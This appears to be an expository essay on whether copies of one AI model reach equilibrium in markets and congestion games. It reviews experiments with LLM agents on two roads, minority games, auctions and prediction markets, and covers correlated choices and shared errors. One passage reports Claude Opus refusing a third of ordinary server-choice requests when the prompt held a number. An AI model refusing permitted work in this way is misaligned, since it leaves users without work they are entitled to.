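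With more bidders, the market can also need more auctions for the approximation to be accurate. The theory treats impressions as a continuum, but a real market has a finite number. Afiouni and Kroer bound the error this causes in a bidder's average spending when the impressions are drawn from the same distribution. With ten bidders and a million impressions, the error is at most about 10 percent of the highest possible value, with 95 percent confidence. With a hundred bidders, the bound rises to about 30 percent. Actual errors are probably much smaller, since the bound has to cover every combination of multipliers at once.

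In first-price auctions, by contrast, the continuum version always has a unique equilibrium, and best responses among paced bidders converge to it without any condition on competition. But the winner of a first-price auction pays its own bid, so pacing, which multiplies all values by one number, is no longer generally the bidder's best strategy.

*Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (Gaitonde, Li and colleagues, 2022) proves that when all bidders adjust their multipliers by a similar rule, the market achieves at least half of the best possible "liquid welfare", even if the multipliers never converge and even if the bidders' values are correlated. Liquid welfare is the total value that bidders get, counting each bidder's value only up to its budget. The guarantee is useful for a platform, but a market can meet it while some bidder could still gain a lot by changing its strategy.

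### One vendor's software for all bidders

Several of the theory's premises hold in advertising because of how platforms work. Budgets are separate, each controller needs to know only its own campaign's spending, and different sets of advertisers compete for different visitors. The second-price rule makes pacing close to a best response, which is much of what the equilibrium premise requires.

Afiouni and Kroer also assume that spending targets are fixed, market conditions are stable, and impressions arrive independently. These assumptions may not hold before a holiday, when many advertisers value the same visitors more at the same time. A very large advertiser might also win some types of impression by the wide margins that cause instability.

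It is already normal for one vendor's software to bid for everyone on a platform. Using the same bidding rule is not in itself a problem, since Balseiro and Gur's equilibrium result assumes that all bidders do. But the copies also share the model that predicts clicks. If it overestimates every click rate by 20 percent, all bids and prices rise by 20 percent and everyone overspends together. Adding more advertisers doesn't average the error out. Pacing corrects it, at least if all the advertisers had been spending their full budgets, because each copy then cuts its multiplier by a sixth and the bids return to where they were.

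Pacing cannot correct an error about only one type of visitor, because each bidder applies a single multiplier to all types. Every copy would overspend on those visitors and underspend on others while the error lasted. A vendor that set the multipliers jointly would cause a different problem, because it would in effect be one large bidder.

### Sellers who price from their own stock

Yang develops the pricing game in enough detail to check the theorems' conditions. Periods are so short that a firm sells at most one unit in each. A firm's state consists of its stock and a fixed type, which covers differences such as storage costs or popularity, so one policy can serve quite different firms. Each firm picks its price from a finite list, and its chance of a sale depends on its own type and price and those of the other firms. A rival's stock directly affects demand only when it runs out and the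 rival drops out.

The main condition is that the chance of a sale changes continuously with the distribution of rivals' types and prices. With finitely many stock levels and prices, this implies the theorems' four continuity conditions, and Yang proves that an equilibrium policy exists. In a second version, a firm that runs out of stock pays to refill it by the next period. Stocks then no longer only fall, and Yang's result for games without a fixed end applies.

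In one form of demand that fits the model, each offer has a score that falls as its price rises. A firm's chance of a sale is a constant times its score, divided by the average score in the market. For example, suppose the constant is 0.4 and the score is 1 for a price of 10 dollars, 0.7 for 12 dollars and 0.4 for a firm that has sold out. Two weeks are left, each firm can sell one unit a week, and storage is free.

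In the last week, every firm with stock should charge 10 dollars, because charging 12 dollars loses too many sales. A firm with two units should also charge 10 dollars in the first week, since it will have a unit for the last week anyway. If a firm with one unit sells it in the first week, it gives up what it could expect to earn in the last week, so 12 dollars is the better first-week price if that amount is more than 5.33 dollars.

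Suppose 30 percent of firms have already sold out, 40 percent have one unit and 30 percent have two. If the firms with one unit charge 12 dollars, 40 percent of them sell it, and 46 percent of all firms have nothing left by the last week. A firm that still has a unit that week can expect to earn 5.52 dollars from it, so 12 dollars was the right price. But if half the firms had started with one unit and half with two, only 20 percent would sell out at that price. A firm with a unit left in the last week could then expect to earn only 4.55 dollars from it, so a firm with one unit should charge 10 dollars from the start.

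The first of these policies is still an exact equilibrium with only ten firms in the same proportions, at least among policies that use only a firm's own stock. A firm with one unit can expect 8.15 dollars over the two weeks if it starts by charging 12 dollars, and 8.10 dollars if it starts by charging 10.

### Computations with thirty firms

Yang cites computational evidence from *A Nonatomic-Game Approach to Dynamic Pricing under Competition* (Yang and Xia, 2013), which studies a continuous-time pricing game where all firms adopt the equilibrium policy of the continuum model. According to Yang, this policy did well in a finite market with as few as 30 firms. This is limited evidence for Yang's suggestion that populations "in the tens" might be enough, because the computations cover only one kind of pricing game, assume a form of demand, and involve no actual firms.

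Later models of similar games have different equilibrium policies. Donnelly and Li (2022), in *Dynamic Inventory Management with Mean-Field Competition*, find that competition leads to more sales and lower average prices, but that stronger competition does not always lower the price a firm should charge at a given stock level. In *Fare Game* (2025), a model of ticket sellers, stronger competition lowers the price at every stock level, and firms sell more slowly. A pricing agent therefore needs a good model of demand in its particular market, because it can't work out its policy from only its stock and a general idea of competition.

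Yang had in mind markets such as travel websites, where tens or even hundreds of providers compete. Each provider has its own stock and sells it separately, but it is less certain that demand varies continuously with price. Yang mentions a model by Xu and Hopp in which only the cheapest seller sells anything. Customers who sort hotels by price may behave similarly, in which case a single cheaper hotel can take nearly all the demand, however many hotels there are.

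Independent demand is also an assumption, and it fails if a city cancels a festival and all its hotels lose guests at once. Yang expects the approach to extend to such common shocks, but the forecast would have to depend on the shocks that have occurred. *Dynamic Data Pricing* (2025) gives an example with many sellers of data, whose policies respond to a common shock as well as to their own. With *n* sellers, none can gain more than an amount proportional to 1/*n* by deviating, so the bound for 1,000 sellers is a tenth of the bound for 100. Hotels could also respond to a cancelled festival, because they would all hear about it, but they could not respond to an error in a demand forecast they all bought from the same vendor unless someone noticed the error.

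A shared pricing tool can also have the wrong policy for the season. In the example with two weeks left, suppose a vendor developed its tool in a year when all firms still had stock, so every copy with one unit charges 10 dollars. In a year when 30 percent of firms have sold out, a single copy that switched to 12 dollars would earn about 5 cents more, or 0.7 percent, even in a market with a million firms.

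## Is the policy the copies share an equilibrium?

Yang's theorems apply to a shared policy only if it meets a fixed-point condition: it must be a best response to the aggregate it produces. If it isn't, and one copy could gain by deviating, so could every other copy in the same state.

On the two identical roads, a policy can simply be a probability *p* of taking Route A. In a large population, a share *p* of the drivers then takes Route A, making it slower than Route B by 160(*p* − ½) minutes. If *p* is above ½, a driver's best response is to always take Route B, and if *p* is below ½, it is to always take Route A. The roads are equally fast only at *p* = ½, so this is the only equilibrium in which all drivers use the same probability.

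Copies could also split up without randomizing. If each copy's state included a serial number, one shared rule could send even-numbered copies down Route A and odd-numbered copies down Route B.

The average travel time can look good even when a policy is far from equilibrium. If *p* is 0.6, drivers average 61.6 minutes, only 1.6 more than with an even split. But Route B takes 52 minutes, so a single driver who always took it would save 9.6 minutes.

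### Fifty copies on two roads

Ezaki and colleagues had 50 agents play this game for 60 rounds. Each agent was a separate call to GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, with reasoning switched off. In the first round, roads were assigned at random. After that, each agent's prompt contained a description of the roads, the agent's own choices and travel times for the last five days, and a request to consider how other drivers might react. The prompt also included a number for each agent, so the agents could in principle have split into odd and even groups.

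There were four versions of the game, with ten runs each. In the first, agents had only their own history. In the others they also received a daily message, which was the same for everyone:

- yesterday's travel times on both roads
- a tip naming the road that had been less crowded the day before
- the same tip, plus a warning that many drivers were expected to see it and switch to that road, which might then become congested

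| Information | Average travel time (minutes) | Share taking yesterday's less crowded road | Time for one agent that did the opposite (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own history only | 96 | 96% | 25 |
| Yesterday's times | 71 | 69% | 46 |
| Tip | 64 | 54% | 58 |
| Tip and warning | 95 | 4% | 25 |

Fifty drivers who flipped coins would average 60.8 minutes. The last column, calculated from the shares beside it, gives the approximate time for a single agent that always took the road most of the others avoided. The gap between this time and the average travel time is what an agent could gain by deviating, and it was not close to zero in any version of the game.

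When the agents had only their own history, they followed a policy that mapped states to actions, where the state was an agent's memory of its last five days. In one run, 29 agents were on one road and 21 on the other after the second round. The next morning, everyone on the slower road switched and only two agents on the faster road did, which put 48 agents on the same road. From then on, nearly everyone changed roads every morning. Switching after a slow day makes sense if the other drivers stay where they are, but most of them had also just had a slow day, so they switched too.

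The warning had the opposite effect. About 96 percent of the agents crowded onto one road and stayed there, apparently because they expected everyone else to leave it. The forecast in the warning was wrong every day because the agents acted on it. With 47 agents on one road and three on the other, an agent on the crowded road needed 95.2 minutes and would have needed only 26.4 if it alone had switched. Yet only 7 percent of agents changed roads on a typical day, and those that reached the emptier road usually went back the next day. Ezaki and colleagues continued all ten runs to round 100, and the crowding persisted in all of them.

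Agents given only the tip came closest to equilibrium because about half of them followed it. Even so, an agent that always ignored the tip would have saved about six minutes.

Ezaki and colleagues divide the travel time above 60 minutes into a part from the agents' average tendency to take a particular road and a part from variation between days. When agents had only their own history, the average tendency accounted for 34.1 of the 34.2 extra minutes. A larger population would not remove this part, because it comes from the policy and not from chance. With the tip, the average tendency added only 0.4 minutes and the variation about 4. Variation would have added less than one minute if the copies had chosen independently, so they may not have done so.

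### Other models, and more reasoning

The researchers also gave the tip, with and without the warning, to two small models from other companies, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Even without the warning, only about a quarter of agents took the recommended road. The warning halved that share and added about 3 minutes to the average trip for Claude and 5 for Gemini. Neither population met the researchers' criterion for being stuck on one road, although three of the five Claude runs with the warning came close to meeting it.

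Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 mini but made GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, worse. With the warning, GPT-5.4 mini agents averaged 70 minutes at low reasoning effort and 75 at medium, compared with 91.5 without reasoning. Without reasoning, Luna agents averaged 68 minutes with the tip and 78 with the warning. At Luna's default reasoning setting, they got stuck on one road in all ten runs and averaged 92 minutes with the tip alone.

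In the run that Ezaki and colleagues examined, 88 percent of Luna's explanations under the tip mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road, compared with 61 percent for GPT-5.4 mini. Luna may have inferred what the warning says without being told. These explanations may not reflect how the model decides, but the problem they describe is general. If reasoning leads every copy to the same definite answer, that answer is wrong for a game where the copies have to split up.

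### People in the same game

Groups of people did much better. Ezaki and colleagues had twelve groups of 20 people play 40 rounds, with a small bonus that depended on each person's own travel times. The groups averaged 62.0 minutes with yesterday's times and 61.8 with the tip and warning. Twenty drivers flipping coins would also average 62.0. Groups of 20 GPT-5.4 mini agents averaged 73 minutes with yesterday's times and 96 with the tip and warning.

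People differed from one another much more than the agents did. Some consistently followed the tip and others consistently avoided it, and on average they took the recommended road 51 percent of the time. Among 100 GPT agents that received the warning, 98 followed the tip on fewer than a tenth of the days. The comparison isn't perfect, because only the agents were asked to think about how other drivers would react.

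Another 240 people played in groups that also included AI agents, all with the tip and warning. There were eight groups of each kind:

| Agents among the 20 drivers | Average for people (minutes) | Average for agents (minutes) | People taking the recommended road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 65% |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 83% |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 91% |

With ten or fifteen agents, people increasingly moved to the road that the agents avoided. They didn't need to know how many agents there were. Their average guesses of the agents' share were between 63 and 69 percent, whether the true share was 25, 50 or 75 percent.

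In practice, people found the gain from deviating within 40 rounds. In the groups with fifteen agents, the agents usually all took the same road. A single agent that joined the five people on the other road would have cut its trip from 80 minutes to 44. In a real market, the policy of such a fleet would hurt its users and benefit competitors who didn't use the model.

### Winning by being in the minority

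In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) studied a similar problem with eleven agents playing the minority game. In each round, every agent picks one of two sides. Agents on the smaller side gain a point and the others lose one. The prompt showed the last three winning sides and the agent's own recent results. Some agents ran Gemini 3.1 Pro and the rest ran Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a smaller model from the same family. Each run lasted 100 rounds, and the first 50 did not count.

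If all eleven agents flip fair coins, none can gain by deviating, and each loses about 0.25 points per round on average because the larger side loses. Eleven copies of Flash-Lite lost 0.26 points each, about the same as with coin flips, while eleven copies of the stronger model lost 0.40 each.

In mixed groups, the stronger model's advantage depended on how many copies of it were playing. A single copy scored 0.11 points per round more than the Flash-Lite agents, but results varied so much between runs that this could be chance. Two or three copies had no advantage, and six copies scored 0.33 points less than the Flash-Lite agents. Six of eleven agents are a majority, so if they lean the same way they tend to lose, whichever side they pick. Only two runs had six copies, but one would expect a policy to be good for one copy and bad for six when nobody has checked it against the aggregate behavior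 it produces.

### Sharing a limited resource

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), three or four agents decide in each round whether to request a unit of a limited resource. Agents that request one win if requests stay within capacity, and the others win if requests exceed it. With four agents and a capacity of two, larger models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overloaded the system in 72.5 percent of rounds, and smaller models did so in 53.8 percent. Agents that each flipped a fair coin would overload it in 31.25 percent.

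Mori and Johnson use coin flips as a benchmark for safety, but flipping coins is not an equilibrium of this game. If the other three agents flip coins, an agent that requests the resource wins half the time, while one that holds back wins only if all three others request it, one time in eight. In the equilibrium where all four agents use the same probability, each requests the resource about 65 percent of the time, and the system is overloaded in 57 percent of rounds. The smaller models' overload rate was therefore close to the equilibrium rate, and the larger models' rate was above it. The runs also differed in their prompts and in how they added randomness, so the gap may have causes other than model size.

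The prompt made a bigger difference than model size. Mori and Johnson gave all three agents in each group the same personality and set the system's capacity to one. Agents told to be cautious overloaded the system in 25 percent of rounds, and agents told to be optimistic overloaded it in 89 percent. An optimistic agent that held back would have won most rounds.

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, compared seven agents with different small language models against seven identical agents that requested the resource at random, with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. When capacity was below about half the number of agents, the random agents caused the fewest overloads. When it was above half, different models that adapted to their results did better. Identical agents can therefore do well if they randomize with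 a suitable probability. However, Johnson's random agents were given a probability based on the capacity, which the agents with language models did not know.

*Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) reports a milder result from a looser version of the problem. Twenty copies of GPT-4o could walk around a simulated space, talk to their neighbors and enter a bar that became uncomfortable when 12 agents were inside. In ten runs, attendance settled slightly above 12. The prompt gave the agents no goal, so we can't tell what one could have gained by deviating.

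### Markets where copies sometimes come closer

*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) repeats an experiment that the economist Vernon Smith published in 1962. Eleven buyers and eleven sellers trade a single good in a double auction, where both sides post offers and a trade happens when a buyer's and a seller's prices meet. Each buyer has a private limit on what it can pay, and each seller has one on what it can accept, all between 75 cents and $3.25. Supply equals demand at $2.00, with six trades per round, but the traders don't know this.

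Three models played five rounds each, in ten separate runs. The table compares the first and last rounds with Smith's results for people. Price spread is the typical distance of prices from $2.00, as a percentage of $2.00.

| Traders | Average price | Price spread | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | $2.33 → $2.13 | 27.6 → 11.7 | 79% → 91% |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.00 → $1.82 | 20.1 → 15.6 | 47% → 67% |
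| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $1.94 → $2.24 | 24.7 → 28.1 | 83% → 72% |
| People (Smith) | $1.80 → $2.03 | 11.8 → 3.5 | not given |

Only GPT-5.4 mini moved steadily toward the competitive price. GPT-5.4 agents mostly improved their offers one cent at a time, and rounds often ended before they had made profitable trades. They might have traded more in longer rounds.

GPT-5.4 mini, the model that got stuck on one road, may be better suited to the auction because the traders have different limits, act one at a time and can see the current offers. A single rule therefore produces different actions for different traders without randomizing. The same is true for firms with different stocks in Yang's pricing game, but not for drivers who face two identical roads.

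*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (Deshpande and Jacobson, 2026) tested whether a model that responds well to a fixed market also reaches equilibrium with copies of itself. In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. In this study, firms also chose how much to invest in cutting costs. The agents had to learn from past results how the market worked.

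GPT-4 found the equilibrium in all three runs against a rival that always played it, and in all three against a rival that always chose the best response to the previous period. It did not reach equilibrium in any of nine runs against a copy of itself. Both firms invested nearly the equilibrium amount but produced less than the equilibrium output, sometimes only half of it, and average prices ranged from 10 percent to more than 80 percent above the equilibrium level. A developer who tests one copy in an existing market could therefore get a good result that no longer holds once its rivals use the same model.

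Deshpande and Jacobson interpret the high prices as tacit collusion, in which firms keep output low without an explicit agreement. They note that the agents invested well, and that firms switching to best responses would have reached equilibrium output in about three periods. This shows that firms that calculate best responses could easily reach the equilibrium, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 deliberately avoided it.

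Low output can also be an equilibrium when the same two firms meet repeatedly, since each can see total output and punish a rival that expands, but firms with a negligible share of the market can't punish rivals this way. In a market with five firms of different sizes run by GPT-4, prices were 12 to 32 percent above equilibrium. When Deshpande and Jacobson replaced the two largest firms with ones that always chose a best response, prices fell almost to the equilibrium level.

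### Training against copies

These experiments used at most 50 agents, and none of the models had been trained for its game. The results therefore concern general models that follow a prompt. Many users will deploy models this way, but a developer could also train a policy to be an equilibrium.

Repeatedly giving every copy the best response to the current aggregate may never settle on an equilibrium. With two identical roads, if everyone is on Route A, the best response is Route B, and once everyone has switched, it is Route A again. Moving the policy only part of the way toward the best response, in smaller and smaller steps, solves the problem. Suppose 90 percent of drivers take Route A, and the first update moves the policy one half of the way toward the faster road, the next one third, then one quarter and so on. The share on Route A goes from 90 percent to 45, 63, 48 and 58 percent,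 and the swings keep shrinking.

*LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (Sun and Li, 2025) uses a rule of this kind. One language model represents a group of similar travelers and keeps a probability for each route. After each simulated day, it selects routes to use more often, and a fixed formula raises their probabilities by a step that shrinks over time. Each traveler then draws a route independently from these probabilities.

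In three road networks, this method came close to equilibrium. When the language model chose the new probabilities itself, traffic remained unstable. The model identified the better route well enough but chose unsuitable probabilities. Shrinking the steps doesn't guarantee an equilibrium, since a model that kept picking the wrong routes would still move the policy in the wrong direction.

Most methods for learning equilibria in mean-field games also use one representative agent in a simulator, according to *Independent Learning in Mean-Field Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2022). Some improve the agent's policy quickly and update the estimated aggregate slowly, so the policy can become a best response before the aggregate changes. A simulated market for training a fleet would have to include the copies, because a policy trained on data from before the fleet existed is at best a good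 response to the old market.

### Learning separately

Yongacoglu and colleagues study agents that learn without central training. Each agent is an *independent learner*, which treats the other agents as part of its environment and learns only from its own observations. They prove that if all agents keep their policies fixed for long enough, each agent's estimates of how good its actions are will converge. This holds whether an agent sees everyone's state, only the aggregate or only its own.

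In Yongacoglu and colleagues' algorithm, an agent keeps its policy if it estimates that the policy is nearly optimal, and otherwise it may try another. When agents can see the aggregate, this process leads to what they call a subjective equilibrium, in which every agent's policy is nearly optimal according to its own estimates. This is weaker than the ε-equilibrium in Yang's theorems, because the estimates can be wrong and an agent might still gain by deviating.

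An advantage of learning separately is that agents can end up with different policies. If there are two roads, some agents could learn to take Route A and others Route B. Copies of one deployed model usually can't do this, because they share weights and an update changes all of them at once. The agents in the two-road experiment remembered their last five days, but the rule that turned those memories into a choice stayed the same for all 60 rounds.

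### Adding randomness on purpose

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words, but a model can vary its wording and still almost always choose the same road. When Ezaki and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0, GPT-5.4 mini agents with the warning still got stuck in all five runs. Mori and Johnson found that reversing an agent's final decision 15 percent of the time preserved more randomness than temperature did.

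Giving agents a random number doesn't ensure that they use it. Chong and colleagues added a private number between 0 and 1 to each agent's prompt and said the agent could use it or ignore it. The stronger model's choices matched the rule of picking side A whenever the number was below one half 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The copies' choices became less alike in groups with two or six copies of the stronger model but not in groups with three, and the model did not regain a clear advantage at any of these group sizes.

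Letting ordinary software draw the action from explicit probabilities is more reliable. In Sun and Li's method, a fixed formula sets these probabilities, and the model only judges which routes are better. An operator could also give copies different instructions. Ezaki and colleagues sent the tip and warning to some of 20 agents and yesterday's travel times to the rest. The average trip took 71 minutes when no agents received the warning, 65 when five did and 95 when all did. Most agents that saw the travel times chose the less crowded road, while most of the warned agents avoided it, so a mixture of the two came closer to an even split.

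The right amount of randomness depends on how many copies there are. Chong and colleagues calculate this for a large minority game in which ordinary agents pick a predictable side 60 percent of the time and copies of a better model pick the other side 80 percent of the time. The copies win as long as they make up less than a quarter of the population. Above that share, they have to replace some of their choices with coin flips to avoid becoming the majority. If they are half the population, they have to do this for at least two thirds of their choices, and if they are 80 percent, for more than nine tenths. A vendor that chose a suitable rate of coin flips at launch would have to raise it as more users adopted the model.

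## Do copies of one model act independently?

Coin flips spread a crowd over two roads only if each agent flips its own coin. In Yang's model, the independent shocks *g* play the role of these separate coins. The nearest equivalent in a language model is sampling, in which the model computes a probability for each possible next word and software draws one at random. Separate calls normally use separate random numbers, so two copies given the same prompt have the same probabilities, but one copy's draw doesn't affect the other's.

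Identical copies can act independently. If 50 copies each take Route A with probability one half, they spread across the routes as 50 strangers each flipping a coin would.

When the probability of choosing a route is close to 0 or 1, sampling does little to vary the copies' choices. If each copy takes Route A with probability 0.99, the draws are still independent and the crowd is even easier to predict, but usually 49 or 50 of the 50 cars are on the same road. The fleet therefore satisfies the independence premise but not the equilibrium premise.

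A shared input causes a different problem. Suppose every copy reads the same bulletin each morning, and its wording makes them take Route A with probability 0.9 on half of all days and 0.1 on the rest. On any given day, the copies still sample independently. Over a year, each copy uses both routes about equally often, so its choices would look like fair coin flips to a tester who watched only that copy. Yet about nine tenths of the copies take the same route every day. A shared error, such as a mistaken belief about demand learned in training, has the same effect if nobody knows in advance which way it will push them.

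### What correlation does to a crowd

The size of this effect depends on the correlation ρ between the choices of any two agents. Suppose each of *n* agents takes Route A half the time. Each choice, counted as 1 for Route A and 0 for Route B, has variance ¼, and each pair of choices has covariance ρ/4. The variance of the total is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the share on Route A:

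¼[1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρ]

In the two-road game of Ezaki and colleagues, the average trip takes 60 minutes plus 160 times the average squared distance of this share from one half. Mean travel time is therefore

60 + 40[1/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)ρ] minutes.

Adding agents shrinks the 1/*n* term but does not change ρ. At ρ = 0.1, the average is 64.7 minutes with 50 agents, and it never falls below 64 minutes.

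The *effective number* of agents is the number of independent agents that would produce the same variance. It equals *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) and cannot exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation | Minutes, 50 agents | Minutes, 10,000 agents | Effective number, 50 agents | Effective number, 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60.8 | 60.0 | 50 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 60.8 | 60.0 | 48 | 909 |
| 0.01 | 61.2 | 60.4 | 34 | 99 |
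| 0.1 | 64.7 | 64.0 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 80.4 | 80.0 | 2 | 2 |

A correlation of 0.001 would be nearly impossible to detect in an experiment with 50 agents, but it would make the average action of 10,000 agents as variable as that of 909 independent ones. The formula also works when correlations differ between pairs, with ρ as the average over all pairs. If 10,000 copies form 100 independent groups of equal size, and the members of each group always act alike, the effective number is 100.

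A shared input can produce a correlation of 0.1 just by making every copy's probability of taking Route A 34 percent half the time and 66 percent the other half. In the two-road experiment, the day-to-day variation among agents that received only the tip was about what a correlation of 0.08 would produce.

Correlation also gives agents a reason to deviate. At ρ = 0.1, an agent that ignored the shared input and flipped its own coin would save about 4 minutes per trip, however large the population. If it knew which road the input favored that day, it could take the other road and save about 17 minutes. The policy is therefore not an ε-equilibrium for any small ε, even though each agent divides its trips evenly between the roads.

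### Nine jobs and two servers

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) describes a simulation that varied only whether the copies in a group shared an input. Each of 16 agents had one job to finish before a deadline. In each of four rounds, an agent could send its job to server A or server B, or wait. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. If a server received too many requests, a lottery decided which to reject. Server A was down for the first two rounds and then recovered, but the agents' status report was two rounds old and still listed it as unavailable.

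To isolate the last decision, the researchers scripted the first three rounds so that nine agents each had one unfinished job and one request left. All nine saw a record of a recent success at server A, and their instructions implied that A would stay up once it had recovered. The servers could together finish eight of the nine jobs, but only six if every agent chose A.

All nine agents choosing A is not an equilibrium, because each has a two-thirds chance of success there and would be certain to succeed by switching to B alone. If all nine choose independently with the same probability, the equilibrium is to pick A 81 percent of the time, which finishes 7.29 jobs on average. The best shared probability would finish 7.40.

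None of the five models finished as many as 7.40 jobs. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all their valid requests to server A and finished about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite sent two thirds of its requests to B, the smaller server, and finished 4.88 jobs.

The researchers then added a random number between 0 and 1 to the prompts, without saying what it was for. In one condition all nine agents in a group saw the same number, and in the other they all saw different ones. Each condition had 24 groups. Both conditions used the same 24 numbers and showed each of them to nine agents, so the full set of prompts was identical and only the grouping differed.

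| Model | Jobs finished, no number | Same number for all | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

Sol sent 160 of 216 requests to A when the agents in a group shared a number and 158 when they didn't. Gemini's totals were 142 and 144. The two conditions look almost the same if we compare only how often the agents chose each server.

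With a shared number, 17 of the 24 Sol groups sent every request to A. The other seven sent nearly everything to B and finished only two to four jobs. Choices within a group had a correlation of about 0.8, so nine agents varied about as much as 1.2 independent ones would. In a separate test with individual numbers, Sol never chose B when its number was below 0.7 and chose it two thirds of the time when the number was higher. Sol was using an unexplained number to choose a server, which helped only when the copies had different numbers.

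Haiku chose A every time, regardless of the numbers. Luna's slight improvement was not statistically significant. The researchers didn't run Opus in this test. In an earlier one, Opus refused a third of the requests when the prompt contained a number, and it finished fewer jobs than when the prompt had no number.

Haiku's problem was that its agents nearly always made the same choice, and this was common across the experiment. In 38 of the 72 final-round conditions that the researchers analyzed, the agents' choices did not vary at all. In the other 34, the researchers estimated each choice's probability from eleven groups and predicted the result of the twelfth, assuming that agents chose independently. On average, the predicted number of finished jobs was off by only 0.06. This check of averages can't rule out every kind of dependence, but it is consistent with agents that strongly favored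 some options and chose independently.

Telling Haiku that nine agents were competing did not change its choices, but an explicit rule did. The rule required agents with a number below 0.22 to choose B and the rest to choose A. Haiku and Sol followed it exactly and finished an average of 7.46 jobs, falling short of eight because the number of agents choosing B varied from group to group.

Crowding doesn't always waste capacity. Groups that sent everything to A lost nothing when they had six unfinished jobs instead of nine, or one more round before the deadline.

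### Names and wording as common signals

Agents in real software rarely receive a number labelled as a random draw, but they receive record numbers, timestamps and account names. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) shows that some models base their choices on these. Agents in groups of four each decided, without communicating, whether to take part in an activity. Their shared loss was the squared difference between the fraction that took part and a target of one third.

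GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash often treated an identifier in the prompt as a very large number and took part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. This worked about as well as independent draws when each agent had its own random identifier. When all four agents had the same identifier, the average participation rate stayed the same, but 91 percent of Sol groups and 88 percent of Gemini groups were unanimous, compared with about a fifth expected from independent choices. The loss was more than three times as high as with independent choices.

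Sol's copies made correlated choices because they applied a nearly deterministic rule to an input that varied between groups but not within them. Identical prompts alone were not enough to cause the correlation. Without any identifier, 39 percent of Sol's groups were unanimous, close to the 33 percent expected if copies had chosen independently at the same participation rate. With reasoning off, Sol followed neither that rule nor a similar one based on divisibility, so reasoning can replace the model's own randomness with a calculation that every copy performs the same way.

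Distinct identifiers can also fail to make agents act independently. One common format begins with the time of creation, so identifiers created in the same millisecond share their leading digits. When agents had identifiers in this format, more than 90 percent of them took part instead of a third. When agents shared an identifier, telling them to choose "at random and independently of the other agents" helped only somewhat, and 61 percent of Sol groups and 69 percent of Gemini groups were still unanimous.

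The wording of a shared report also affects whether copies act alike. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari placed 17 agents on a circle and let each move forward, move back or stay after reading where the others were. GPT-5.4 mini agents gathered at one point in all 12 runs when they read a short numerical summary and in none when they read a histogram. Claude Haiku 4.5 did the reverse when each move covered more distance. The agents had no goal, so the experiment measured synchronization, not losses. Still, it means a platform could change how correlated its users' agents are by changing the layout of a status page, and the same change could have opposite effects on two vendors' models.

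### Errors that copies have in common

In a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay out if an answer is correct, and the price combines their opinions. This works best when the traders make different mistakes. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested markets of up to 40 copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model. Each market covered 50 questions with two possible answers, and the agents took turns trading over three rounds.

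The correlation between two agents' errors was 0.70, so ten agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. The market price indicated the right answer 66 to 70 percent of the time, whether there were 5 agents or 40. A single agent without a market was right 70 percent of the time.

Copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.59 even when they answered separately, so most of the correlation did not come from agents seeing the price before they traded and copying one another's mistakes. Copies can sample independently and still be correlated, because they answer the same questions. For example, if every copy reliably gets the same 30 questions right and the same 20 wrong, the correlation is 1.

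Begin and colleagues attribute much of the correlation to preference training, which makes a model more likely to give the kind of answer that raters prefer. They compared the same models before and after this training. In Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, the correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. In another pair of models it rose from 0.18 to 0.64, but the model before preference training was right only 54 percent of the time, and near-random answers are bound to have a low correlation.

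Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54 with little loss of accuracy. At 1.5, the correlation fell to 0.21, but accuracy also fell, from about 70 percent to 62 percent. Giving the agents different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no apparent loss of accuracy.

The experiment used small models and questions about popular misconceptions, on which models with similar training data are especially likely to agree. The correlation of 0.70 is therefore a poor estimate for pricing agents, for example. But a seller's agent also has to forecast demand, and errors in that forecast matter in the same way.

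### Would different models help?

Begin and colleagues found that errors had a correlation of 0.68 within a model family and 0.40 between families. At a correlation of 0.40, ten agents from ten different families would be equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters, and adding more families could not raise that number above 2.5.

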